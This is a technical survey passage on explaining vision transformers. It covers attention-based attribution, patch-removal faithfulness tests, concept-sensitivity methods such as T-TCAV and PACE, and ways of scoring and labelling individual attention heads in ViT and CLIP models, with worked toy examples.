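Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace chose the substitute attention weights separately for each text and inserted them directly into the model. The model's own attention weights come from parameters trained together with all its other parameters, and finding substitutes for one text at a time doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be one explanation among several, so finding another doesn't refute it.

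To test whether learned weights contain useful information, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred them to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On hospital notes about diabetes, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with weights from the original model. It scored only 0.503 with weights from a model trained to make similar predictions while attending differently. For some tasks, however, attention barely affected the original model's score. On news articles, making all the weights equal reduced the score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights there can't reveal much about the attention layer.

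How far this objection applies to ViTs depends partly on how the number of tokens compares with the size of the value vectors. Each value vector has 64 numbers, and ViT-B/32 has only 50 tokens, so two different sets of weights will give different head outputs unless the value vectors are linearly dependent. ViT-B/16 uses smaller patches and has 197 tokens. Keeping the head's output and the sum of the weights unchanged imposes 65 conditions on 197 weights, which leaves at least 132 independent ways to change the weights without affecting the output. The objection therefore holds for ViT-B/16 even when the scores for a thousand classes must stay constant.

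The reply is also stronger for ViTs, because attention is the only way for information to move between tokens. If a head gives a patch almost no weight, it can take little from that patch's token unless the value vector is very large. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends rollout on similar grounds, as a close readout of how the model routes information to the CLS token. Attention weights are good evidence about where a head could have obtained information. They are weak evidence about what that information did, because a head can attend strongly to a patch without taking anything from it that affects the zebra logit.

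### Removing patches

A common test of these maps is to remove patches in order of importance and see how soon the model fails. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, ran it on ViT-B/16. They set each image's 196 patches to zero one by one, starting with the most important, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A good ranking makes accuracy fall quickly, so this area is small. They then removed the least important patches first, where a good ranking gives a large area, and defined

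$$\text{Faithfulness} = \text{AUC}_{\text{least important first}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{most important first}}$$

Suppose the toy model recognises the zebra as long as the flank is visible. Gradient-weighted attention ranks the flank first, so removing patches starting with the highest-ranked gives accuracies of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The area under these points, joined by straight lines, is 0.17. Starting with the lowest-ranked gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an area of 0.83. The score is the difference between the areas, 0.67. Raw attention ranks the flank last and scores −0.67. Random rankings would score zero on average.

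Su and Luo used this test to evaluate their own method, BiCAM, which multiplies each head's values by the gradient of the class logit and by the attention weights, and then adds up the results over heads and the last eight of twelve layers. It keeps negative scores, so the sky in the toy example would count against "zebra". AGCAM also combines attention with class gradients but discards negative evidence. The scores were:

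| Method | ImageNet | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| LRP | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AGCAM | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Rollout does especially badly on VOC and COCO, whose pictures contain several objects. This is expected, since rollout gives the same map for every object in a picture. The "LRP" in this comparison is an earlier method that combines relevance with attention gradients, so the comparison does not test AttnLRP.

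BiCAM's lead over AGCAM is small. On ImageNet it was slightly worse at finding the most important patches, with an area of 0.165 against AGCAM's 0.161 (lower is better), and came out ahead only because it was better at finding the unimportant ones. BiCAM's settings matter about as much as the choice between the two methods. A temperature of 1 leaves the attention weights as the model computed them, and higher temperatures soften them. On VOC, temperatures of 1, 2 and 3 gave faithfulness scores of 0.447, 0.463 and 0.490. Su and Luo chose 2, which means the maps use different attention weights from the model's own, because those maps overlapped best with the outlines of objects. The overlap was 0.37, compared with 0.105 at a temperature of 1.

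Rollout doesn't always beat raw attention either. In *Token Transformation Matters*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested both on DeiT, a ViT with a different training procedure. On ImageNet, the same difference between the two areas, here in percentage points, was 23 for raw attention and 11 for rollout. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the order reversed, with 11 for raw attention and 22 for rollout. A method that combines gradient-weighted attention across layers scored 42 on ImageNet and 34 on CIFAR-10.

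Wu and colleagues argue that even this method neglects how the model transforms tokens, so they also weight each token by the change in its length and direction. This raised the ImageNet score by less than one point and the CIFAR-10 score by about four. The small ImageNet gain isn't surprising, because the gradient already depends on what the head copies, as in the toy example.

The test is open to question because setting patches to zero, like painting them grey, can lower accuracy simply by making the image unnatural. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) raise the opposite problem, that modern ViTs often keep their prediction when an important region is removed. Across ten architectures, they found that Faithfulness Correlation, a different masking score, was indistinguishable from noise. Removing patches until none remain, over many images, is less vulnerable to this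 because accuracy must eventually collapse. But it checks only how the map ranks the patches, and a map can rank them correctly while tracing a different route through the model from the one that produced the prediction.

Checking whether a map highlights the object is also unreliable. Nishankar and colleagues report that, on pictures with large central objects, a fixed central blob that doesn't depend on the image did better than most real methods on one measure of localisation. When they extended attention-aware LRP in the obvious way to ViTs that merge patches or attend within small windows, the total relevance fell to zero or grew several times over, but the maps still located the objects well.

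### From patches to heads

Nearly all these methods rank patches, and most add or average over the heads, so a high score for the flank could come from one head or from all twelve in a layer. The scores also concern a class, so ranking patches or heads for the concept "striped" requires something more, such as combining attention with a CAV.

There are exceptions. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) applies LRP to a text transformer but stops at the layer of interest, so each head gets a relevance score. *GMAR* (2025) compares the weights of individual heads in a gradient-based version of rollout for ViTs.

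Grad-SAM can also score each head separately by summing over patches instead of heads, but clipping can then overstate a head's contribution. The toy head's products add up to 0.7, which equals its contribution to the zebra logit, but the clipped products add up to 1.3. A head with products of 2 and −2 would score 2 while adding nothing to the logit.

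## Weighting concept sensitivity by attention

The directional derivative along a CAV measures how a class logit responds to a concept, and attention weights show which patches the model attends to. Eggen and colleagues combine the two in T-TCAV, which computes a concept sensitivity for each token and weights it by the CLS token's attention to that token.

### From tokens to a score

Every token in ViT-B/16 is a vector of 768 numbers at every layer, so a single vector of that length can be compared with any token. To make a CAV $v$ for a layer, Eggen and colleagues train a logistic regression on individual tokens from the concept and comparison pictures. The labels apply to whole pictures, so a patch of grass in a striped picture seems to count as "striped" too.

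Let $a$ now stand for all $N$ tokens at the layer, and let $[\nabla g_c(a)]_i$ be the part of the logit's gradient that belongs to token $i$. The token's sensitivity and its attention weight, averaged over the layer's $H$ heads, are

$$s_i = [\nabla g_c(a)]_i \cdot v, \qquad \bar A_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{h}_{\text{CLS},i}$$

Multiplying the two and averaging over the tokens gives one number for the picture. T-TCAV then counts pictures in the same way as the TCAV score:

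$$S^{\text{attn}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar A_i\, s_i, \qquad \text{T-TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : S^{\text{attn}}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

Suppose a picture has three tokens with sensitivities of 0.2, 0.2 and −0.3. Their plain average is about 0.03, so the concept seems to favour the class and the picture would count towards the score. If the attention weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the weighted terms are 0.02, 0.02 and −0.24. Their average is about −0.07, so the picture would no longer count.

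The two averages measure how the logit responds to different changes in the activations. The plain sum of the sensitivities is the rate at which the logit changes when one adds the same small multiple of $v$ to every token. The weighted sum is the rate when each token receives $v$ in proportion to its attention weight. Weighting therefore doesn't correct an error in the plain average, and one needs a reason to prefer the weighted one.

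### Why weight by attention?

Eggen and colleagues justify the weighting by how attention and sensitivity change with depth. For images from four classes, they measured the variance across tokens of the CLS token's attention weights and of the unweighted sensitivities. In early layers, the CLS token attends almost equally to all patches, while sensitivity varies a lot across tokens. In deeper layers, attention concentrates on a few patches and the sensitivities become more uniform. They hypothesize that attention spreads information about the concept between tokens, so that even patches without stripes encode something about stripes. Weighting by attention would then restore some selectivity by emphasizing the tokens that the model uses.

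But variance can also fall because all the sensitivities shrink towards zero. The patch tokens' derivatives are exactly zero after the last layer, and they may already be small a few layers earlier. Eggen and colleagues normalised the values to put both curves on one scale, which makes it hard to tell how much of the trend comes from shrinking.

Another problem is that the gradient already includes attention. In the last layer, a patch can affect the logits only if the CLS token attends to it, so each patch's sensitivity contains its attention weights as a factor. T-TCAV multiplies by attention a second time. Suppose one head attends to three patches with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and their sensitivities per unit of attention are 0.9, 0.9 and −0.2. The actual sensitivities are 0.09, 0.09 and −0.16, which sum to 0.02, so adding the concept to all three patches would raise the logit slightly.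 Weighting the sensitivities by attention again changes the sum to −0.11, which has the wrong sign.

In earlier layers, the gradient also includes what a patch contributes through other patches. The CLS token's attention in those layers does not capture these contributions, so weighting by this attention would understate the importance of patches that contribute indirectly.

There is also evidence that information about a concept does not become evenly spread. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein et al., 2025) measured each token's concept activation, the dot product of the token with the concept vector. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a model that processes images and text, it compared tokens inside regions labelled with the concept to tokens from images without the concept. The share of the first group with higher activations than 98% of the second grew with depth and levelled off in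 the middle layers. The share peaked at only about 0.4 on average, yet most images with the concept had at least one such token.

Goldberg and colleagues explain this with a simplified head that both attends and writes along the concept vector. If token $i$ has activation $c_i$, the head changes it to

$$c_i' = c_i + \lambda\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,c_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\gamma\,c_i c_j)}{\sum_m \exp(\gamma\,c_i c_m)}$$

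where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are the strengths of its attention and its writing along the concept vector. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, two tokens with activations of 2 and 1 move to about 2.94 and 1.87. The gap between them grows from 1 to 1.07, while their ratio falls from 2 to 1.58. Goldberg and colleagues prove that gaps always grow under this rule, and that gaps among the highest activations grow faster as long as the attention-weighted activations are skewed towards high values. Relative differences among the top tokens eventually fade, but they argue that real models have too few layers to reach that stage.

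These results weaken the proposed explanation for the trend in T-TCAV's sensitivities, because sensitivity can become uniform while the concept stays concentrated in a few tokens. They don't directly contradict the trend itself, since activation measures how much of the concept a token contains, whereas sensitivity measures how the logit would respond to more of it.

### T-TCAV in ViT-B/16

Eggen and colleagues computed T-TCAV scores at every layer of ViT-B/16 for four ImageNet classes: dalmatian, dog sled, fire engine and zebra. For each concept they used 120 positive images and 120 negatives drawn at random from the images of the other concepts, so the vectors are relative CAVs. They repeated this with 50 random negative sets and calculated each score on 200 images of the class. They used a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5.

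The concept expected to fit a class best often scored highest in the deeper layers. Eggen and colleagues suggest that the model relies increasingly on the most relevant concepts towards the end of its computation. The scores also varied considerably, which the researchers attribute to unstable CAVs.

"Siberian husky" was an exception. It had low scores for dog sled, and in one picture of a sled team the dogs had strongly negative values. Eggen and colleagues suggest that the CAV may contain too little information for the classification or may represent something else common in the husky pictures. Both explanations concern the CAV, but the model might also treat a husky as evidence for the competing class "Siberian husky", which would lower the dog sled score even if the CAV were perfect.

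They also mapped the weighted sensitivities onto individual pictures. For stripes and zebras, more of the striped area had positive values in layer 10 than in layer 5, but so did more of the surroundings. For dots and dalmatians in layer 6, the spots had positive values in one picture and partly negative values in another.

The t-test is a weak filter here because an average score barely above neutral can pass it. If the 50 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average has a standard error of about 0.014, so an average of 0.53 is already significant.

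Eggen and colleagues did not test T-TCAV for faithfulness. They followed the earlier TCAV protocol because concept-based explanations have no standard metrics, and they regard developing such metrics as a separate task. They also computed ordinary TCAV scores under the same conditions, but comparing the two can't show which is closer to the model's computation. They did test their other method, which ranks the words of a text, by masking words and measuring the change in the output. Scores from attention alone did notably worse than scores that also used gradients, in line with the wider dispute over whether attention explains a model's output.

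### PACE: attention as a count of patches

T-TCAV requires someone to name the concept in advance. *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (Wang, Tan and Wang, 2024) instead uses attention to discover concepts. Its method, PACE, describes the patch tokens of a ViT's final layer as a mixture of $K$ clusters. Each cluster is a concept, with a mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$.

PACE assumes that every picture arises as follows:

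1. The picture draws a set of concept proportions $\theta$, for example 70% petal and 30% leaf.
2. Each patch draws one concept according to these proportions.
3. The patch's token $e_j$ comes from the normal distribution for that concept, and counts as $J \bar A_j$ observations, where $J$ is the number of patches.
4. The ViT's predicted label comes from a linear classifier applied to the average of the patches' concepts.

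In a picture of ten patches, a patch with an attention weight of 0.2 thus counts as two patches. Fitting reverses the process by finding the concepts and proportions that best account for the tokens and labels. If $\phi_{jk}$ is the estimated probability that patch $j$ belongs to concept $k$, the concept's mean is

$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_j \phi_{jk}\,\bar A_j\,e_j}{\sum_j \phi_{jk}\,\bar A_j}$$

with the sums running over the patches of all pictures. Suppose three patches certainly belong to one concept, their tokens are the single numbers 1, 1 and 4, and their attention weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The concept's mean is 3.4, where equal weights would give 2. Attention also weights the picture's concept proportions, but the classifier in the last step uses a plain average over patches.

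Wang and colleagues judge explanations by five criteria. They measure faithfulness by how accurately a logistic regression predicts the ViT's label from an image's concept proportions. They measure stability by the relative change in these proportions when the image changes slightly, and sparsity by the share of proportions close to zero. Multi-level structure means the method describes concepts at the dataset, image and patch levels. Parsimony means using few concepts overall.

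They compared PACE with five methods on a synthetic set of coloured pictures and on photographs of flowers, cars and birds. SHAP and LIME alter the input and observe the output, Saliency and AGI use gradients, and CRAFT extracts concepts by factorising activations. The averages over the four datasets were:

| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Stability (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) |
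|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.44 | 2.02 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Saliency | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| AGI | 0.59 | 1.74 | 0.04 |
| CRAFT | 0.15 | 1.85 | 0.23 |
| PACE | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

PACE and CRAFT used 100 concepts, while the other methods gave 768 values per picture. In the synthetic set, red and yellow pictures form one class and green and blue pictures form the other. PACE's top four concepts matched these four colours. On cars, PACE's faithfulness of 0.50 only equalled Saliency's.

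The faithfulness scores are less impressive than they look, because PACE receives the ViT's predicted label when it infers a picture's concepts, even for test pictures. The regression therefore predicts the label from concepts inferred partly to fit it. The stability test has a similar problem, since PACE's objective rewards similar concepts for a picture and its altered copy, and the test uses the same kind of alterations. Neither test changes anything inside the ViT, so a high score shows only that the concepts correlate with its predictions. Wang and colleagues also do not report results for PACE with equal weights for all patches, so it is unclear whether attention contributed to the scores.

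### Which head?

T-TCAV identifies the tokens and layers where a concept seems to matter, and PACE identifies the tokens in the final layer. Neither identifies a head, because both average the attention weights over heads first.

Suppose one head gives three patches attention weights of 0, 0 and 1, and another gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The average weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Two heads that both have weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 have the same average, so T-TCAV would give both pairs the same score.

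Without the averaging, each head's score would be $\sum_i A^{h}_{\text{CLS},i}\,s_i$. With the earlier sensitivities of 0.2, 0.2 and −0.3, the first head of the unequal pair would score −0.3 and the second −0.1. But these sensitivities describe how the whole model responds to each token, so two heads with the same attention weights would get the same score regardless of what they wrote to the residual stream. The logit's gradient with respect to a head's output can't distinguish them either, because all the heads in a layer add their outputs to the same residual stream and so have the same gradient.

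A head's score must therefore include what that head copies. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, use a direction $u$ in the head's own value space. If $V_j = v_j \cdot u$ is the strength of this direction in the value vector of patch $j$, the strength in the head's output is

$$F = \sum_j A_j V_j$$

They then differentiate with respect to the attention score $z_j$, the number that enters the softmax:

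$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

If a head has attention weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and strengths of 0.2, 0.2 and −0.3, then $F$ is −0.2 and the derivatives are 0.04, 0.04 and −0.08. A patch scores highly only if the head attends to it and it contains more of the direction than the head's current output does. Both the attention weight and this difference are specific to this head.

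For a named concept with a vector $v$ in the residual stream, a suitable direction is $u = W_O^\top v$, because the dot product of $u$ with the head's averaged values equals that of $v$ with the head's output. Liu and colleagues instead draw many random directions. They paste text onto pictures, rank heads by the extent to which the positive derivatives fall on the text, and then alter the top heads to test whether the text misleads the model less easily.

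Goldberg and colleagues also check whether the concept influences where a head attends, by measuring how well $W_Q^\top W_K$ aligns with the concept vector. In every model they studied, they found heads for every concept where both this product and $W_O W_V$ had positive alignment. That alone is weak evidence, since a quarter of all heads would qualify if the signs were random and independent. Stronger evidence is that disabling these heads narrowed the gaps between the most strongly activated tokens and the rest more than disabling random heads did.

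The alignment scores that Su and colleagues use measure what a head writes but not how it affects the prediction. To include the effect, one can multiply the amount the head writes along $v$ by the logit's sensitivity along $v$ at that point. If a head writes 0.5 along the stripes vector and the zebra logit rises by 2 per unit, removing the stripes component from the head's output should lower the logit by about 1. This estimate assumes that the rest of the model responds linearly, which one can check only by removing the component and measuring the change.

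## Scoring heads by what they write

A head's output at the CLS token and the concept vector both have 768 numbers, so one can take their dot product. If the concept is a class and its vector is the class row $w_c$, the dot product is the head's direct contribution to the class logit, up to the rescaling in the final layer normalisation. For a concept such as "striped", if the concept vector has length 1, the dot product measures how much of the concept the head adds to the residual stream.

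### SAMD and SAMI

Su and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors instead of the dot product. Their method, Scalable Attention Module Discovery (SAMD), runs a set $D_p$ of pictures that show the concept through the model and gives each head the score

$$\text{score}_{l,h} = \frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{x \in D_p} \frac{a_{l,h}(x)\cdot v_c}{\|a_{l,h}(x)\|\,\|v_c\|}$$

where $a_{l,h}(x)$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ and $v_c$ is the concept vector. The $K$ heads with the highest scores form the concept's "module". The method needs one pass through the model for each picture and no gradients. To choose $K$, Su and colleagues sort the scores and look for a gap between the top few heads and the rest.

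They then test the module with Scalar Attention Module Intervention (SAMI), which multiplies the outputs of its heads by a number $s$ while the model runs. If $M$ is the module, each layer becomes

$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + \sum_{h \notin M} a_{l,h} + s\sum_{h \in M} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

Setting $s$ to 1 leaves the model unchanged, setting it to 0 removes the heads' outputs, and setting it to −1 reverses them. Multiplying the heads' output matrices $W_O$ by $s$ has the same effect. For three heads in ViT-B/32, that means changing 3 × 64 × 768 = 147,456 weights, less than 0.2% of the model.

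Later layers receive the altered outputs and respond to them, so SAMI includes indirect effects. The SAMD score does not.

### Cosine and projection

SAMD uses cosine, so its ranking ignores how large each head's output is. Suppose the concept vector is (1, 0) and two heads write (0.3, 0.1) and (3, 4). Their cosines with the concept are 0.95 and 0.6, so SAMD ranks the first head higher. But their projections onto the concept are 0.3 and 3, so the second head adds ten times as much of it. If (1, 0) is the zebra row, reversing the first head lowers the zebra logit by 0.6 and reversing the second lowers it by 6.

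Ranking heads by projection finds those that contribute most to the logit. The cosine is high when a head writes little besides the concept. Reversing the second head would also move the other coordinate by −8, which would change the logit of any class whose row includes that coordinate. Ranking by cosine therefore favours heads that one can reverse with few side effects.

The cosine also weights every picture equally, however little the head writes for it. If a head writes (0.1, 0) for one zebra picture and (−3, 4) for another, its cosines are 1 and −0.6, which average 0.2. Its projections are 0.1 and −3, which average −1.45. The head gets a positive cosine score even though it counts against "zebra" on average.

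Real cosines are likely to be much smaller than in these examples. A head's outputs lie in a subspace of at most 64 of the 768 dimensions. An unrelated concept vector would have only about a twelfth of its squared length in that subspace, so no output of that head could have a cosine above roughly $\sqrt{1/12} \approx 0.29$ with the concept. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.04, and the highest of 144 such cosines would be about 0.1. Scores for random vectors would therefore be a useful baseline, but Su and colleagues' 2025 paper doesn't give any.

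### Three heads per class in ViT-B/32

For their vision experiment, Su and colleagues took a ViT-B/32 pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset and fine-tuned on the thousand ImageNet classes. They used each class's row as its concept vector and 200 training images of the class as the concept pictures. They scored the heads by their outputs at the CLS token and kept three per class. The module for "tabby cat" lies at the very end of the network.

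They then varied $s$ between −1 and 1 and measured accuracy on the target class and error on the whole validation set. Target accuracy fell quickly as $s$ decreased and, averaged over all classes, approached 0% when $s$ was negative. The overall error rose much less. It rose more for some targets than for others, and Su and colleagues suspect that the model also loses its ability to recognise similar classes.

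Accuracy on the nearest classes would test this suspicion better than the overall error does. Each class makes up a thousandth of the validation set, so if ten other kinds of cat each lost half their accuracy, overall accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point.

The small size of these modules also limits how specific they can be. The twelve heads in the last layer form only 220 sets of three, so if every module lay in that layer, each set would serve four or five of the thousand classes on average. The last two layers together form 2,024 sets, but most heads would still belong to many modules. A head in the tabby cat module must therefore also serve other classes, presumably by writing different vectors for different pictures.

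### How much follows from the score

Fold the fixed parts of the final normalisation into $w_c$ and hold its scale $\sigma$ constant. Ignoring how later components respond, multiplying the module's outputs by $s$ then changes the class logit by

$$\Delta = \frac{s-1}{\sigma}\sum_{(l,h)\in M} w_c \cdot a_{l,h} = \frac{s-1}{\sigma}\sum_{(l,h)\in M} \|w_c\|\,\|a_{l,h}\|\cos\theta_{l,h}$$

SAMD selects heads for which $\cos\theta_{l,h}$ is high, so the sum is usually positive. When it is positive, $\Delta$ is negative for any $s$ below 1. The test is nearly circular, because the method selects heads that push the logit up and the test then shows that reversing them pushes it down. For heads in the last layer, only that layer's MLP and the final normalisation could make the outcome differ from the formula.

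The size of the effect is less predictable. Suppose a picture has a zebra logit of 12 and a horse logit of 9, and the three heads together contribute 3 to the first and 0.5 to the second. With $s = 0$, the logits become 9 and 8.5, so the model still predicts a zebra. With $s = -1$, they become 6 and 8, so it predicts a horse. The prediction changes at $s = -0.2$. If the 144 heads and twelve MLPs had contributed equally to a lead of 10 points, each would account for about 0.06, and reversing three heads would reduce the lead by only 0.4.

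So the fall to near 0% shows that a few heads contribute much of the class's lead over its competitors, or that later components amplify the change. The score alone doesn't guarantee either. Results at $s = 0$ better indicate whether the model needs the heads, because reversing their output also adds evidence against the class that the model would not normally produce. Replacing the output with something other than zero could also change the answer.

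The small loss on other classes has more than one explanation. Su and colleagues reverse the whole output of each head, so on a picture of a lorry they reverse whatever the heads wrote about the lorry. If the model still classifies lorries accurately, the other heads and the MLPs must supply enough evidence for that class. But suppose the zebra row is (1, 0) and a head writes (2, 0) on every picture, whether it shows a zebra or a lorry. SAMD would give this head a perfect score of 1. Reversing its output would lower the zebra logit by 4 on every picture. The model would then miss zebras but classify lorries almost as well as before, because the zebra logit was already well below the lorry logit on those pictures. This matches the reported pattern, even though the head's output contains no information about whether the picture shows a zebra.

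SAMD can't detect this because it uses only pictures of the concept. Subtracting each head's average score on other pictures could correct for it. Reversing three other heads from the same layers would test whether the fall depends on which heads are selected. The 2025 paper does neither. The abstract of the version by Su and colleagues for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, makes the same claim about ImageNet accuracy and mentions no new baseline for it.

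Su and colleagues describe their attribution as non-causal, say that a module may contain too many heads or too few, and acknowledge that they haven't analysed how stable the selection is.

### Why the heads are late

Su and colleagues relate the position of the tabby cat module to the long-standing finding that vision networks detect edges first and more abstract concepts later. But the score would favour late layers even if early heads contributed most to recognising the class, because the class row is defined at the end of the network.

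Suppose the zebra row is (1, 0). If a head in layer 3 writes (0, 1) for stripes and a head in layer 11 converts this to (1, 0), their cosines with the row are 0 and 1, but removing either head would lower the zebra logit by the same amount.

A vector made at an earlier layer could find the first head, but its results might conflict with those from other layers. The position of a module found with class rows shows where the model writes class evidence in its final form, but gives little information about where it first recognises the animal.

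### Labelling CLIP's heads with text

Researchers can avoid choosing the concept in advance by asking which of many descriptions best matches a head's output. CLIP makes this possible because text and images share a space. Gandelsman and colleagues split the image embedding into a term for every layer $l$, head $h$ and patch $i$:

$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,A^{l,h}_{\text{CLS},i}\,W_O^{l,h}W_V^{l,h}\,x_i^{(l-1)}$$

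$P$ is the linear map from the final CLS token to the shared space, and $x_i^{(l-1)}$ is the normalised token that the head reads. Summing the terms over patches gives the head's direct contribution, and summing them over layers and heads gives the patch's direct contribution. The dot product of either contribution with a text embedding measures how much it contributes to the match with that text, before the cosine similarity rescales the total.

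Summing over heads produces a heatmap for any description. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, these heatmaps classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 65.7% for raw attention, 60.6% for rollout and 70.3% for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. The improvement over raw attention is consistent with the earlier point that attention weights omit what a head copies, but a map can outline an object well without accurately reflecting the model's computation.

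To label a head, Gandelsman and colleagues developed an algorithm called TEXTSPAN. It starts with the head's contributions for many pictures and a pool of text embeddings, and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the dot product of every text embedding with every contribution.
2. Select the text whose dot products vary most across the pictures.
3. Remove that text's direction from the contributions and from the remaining texts.

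For example, suppose a head's contributions to four pictures differ from its average by (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.8, 0.6) and "round" at (0, 1). The variances of their dot products are 2, 1.46 and 0.5, so the algorithm selects "red". The third step then sets the first coordinate to zero, which turns "crimson" into (0, 0.6) and reduces its variance to 0.18, so "round" comes second. This step keeps the list from filling up with near-synonyms.

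Unlike SAMD, TEXTSPAN measures how a head's output varies across images. If a head writes the same vector for every image, its output has no variance, so TEXTSPAN would not label the head with that vector.

Gandelsman and colleagues applied TEXTSPAN to the 64 heads in the last four layers of a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, using a pool of 3,498 descriptions generated with ChatGPT. To test the result, they projected each head's contribution onto 60 descriptions chosen for it and replaced all other terms in the final sum with their averages. ImageNet accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model.

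This result is less surprising than it looks, because each head in ViT-L/14 works with 64 numbers. Its outputs therefore span only about 64 dimensions, and 60 independent directions cover nearly all of them, whatever their labels. The comparison between pools is better evidence, because the ChatGPT pool preserved more accuracy than common English words or random vectors for every number of descriptions tested, from 10 to 60.

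The labels also depend on the pool of descriptions. After seeing initial results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of the patterns they had found, such as colours and letters. Adding colours to the pool makes it easier for a head's top five descriptions to all be colours. The researchers also named the heads' roles by hand, which requires judgement when a head's top descriptions mix several themes.

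A test on Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, checks whether these labels are useful. CLIP tends to misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so heads that represent location may be contributing misleading evidence. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of the heads they had labelled as location heads with their averages. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was:

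| Heads averaged out | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five draws | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The labelled heads did best in all three models, even against the best of five random draws, which is a demanding control. But the random heads also did surprisingly well, producing more than half of the improvement in ViT-B/16 and about 40% of the 25-point gain in ViT-L/14. Without this control, one would have attributed all 25 points to the location labels.

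This experiment is less circular than the one with class rows. Text descriptions of places determined which heads to change, and the outcome measured was accuracy on birds, so an improvement wasn't guaranteed. But the change affects only the final sum, so the experiment can't show what the location heads contribute through later layers.

*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) extended the labelling to six CLIP-like models and found that heads in larger models were generally easier to interpret. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* extends the approach to units smaller than a head. It splits the image embedding of a convolutional CLIP model into contributions from individual neuron-head pairs, each of which can be compared with text.

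### Models without a text encoder

Most ViTs have no text encoder, and some also lack a simple sequence of attention layers. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) adapts the approach to such models in two steps. Its first algorithm, RepDecompose, works backwards from the final image vector through the model's recorded operations, splitting every sum into its terms and stopping at nonlinear operations. This gives a direct contribution $c_i$ for each head and MLP, even in models that merge patches or attend within windows.

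The second algorithm, CompAlign, learns a linear map $f_i$ for each component so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's embedding $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ of the same picture. It minimises the average over pictures of

$$1 - \cos\!\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big) + \lambda \sum_i \|f_i^\top f_i - I\|$$

The last term pushes each map towards a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths and angles. Without this term, a map could enlarge a minor part of a head's contribution and make it look like the head's main role.

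Balasubramanian and colleagues checked the maps on DeiT, which has its own class rows. They used TEXTSPAN to find the ten class names that best describe each component, first with DeiT's class rows and then with CLIP's text embeddings after mapping. On average, 18.5% of the names matched exactly, compared with 15.5% without the last term and 8% with a single map for all components. Two random lists of ten names from a thousand classes would share about 1%. The maps therefore preserve some of each component's role, but the resulting labels can differ considerably from those based on the model's own classes.

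They also replaced labels with continuous scores, because several components often encode one property and one component can encode several. For a property such as "pattern", they embed example phrases ("spotted pattern", "striped pattern" and so on) and take the subspace $B$ that these span. With $\Pi_B$ for projection onto this subspace, the score of component $i$ is the correlation across pictures

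$$\text{score}_i = \text{corr}\Big(\Pi_B f_i(c_i),\ \Pi_B \sum_j f_j(c_j)\Big)$$

Each component is part of the sum, so it correlates with the sum even if it is unrelated to every other component. If the 65 components analysed in DeiT were independent and had equal spread, each would score about $1/\sqrt{65} \approx 0.12$. A component with three times the spread of the others would score 0.35. Size therefore affects this ranking, but it would not affect a ranking by cosine.

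To validate the scores, Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their ranking of components with a second measure of how closely each component's similarity to a phrase tracked CLIP's own. The average rank correlations for five models ranged from 0.68 to 0.85. However, both measures use the same learned maps, so an error in a map could affect them in the same way.

Image retrieval is a more independent check, because the learned maps only help choose the components, and pictures are compared using the model's own vectors. For a handbag with a leopard print, the components for "pattern" retrieved leopards, while those for "fabric" retrieved bags in a similar glossy material. These examples were selected, and Balasubramanian and colleagues adjusted the number of components for each picture.

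Averaging out the ten components most specific to location in each of six models raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in all six. For example, it rose from 50.7% to 74.4% in CLIP, from 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT, and from 96.7% to 97.8% in DINOv2, a model trained without labels. Each model was compared only with its unmodified version, so it is unclear how much averaging out random components would have raised accuracy.

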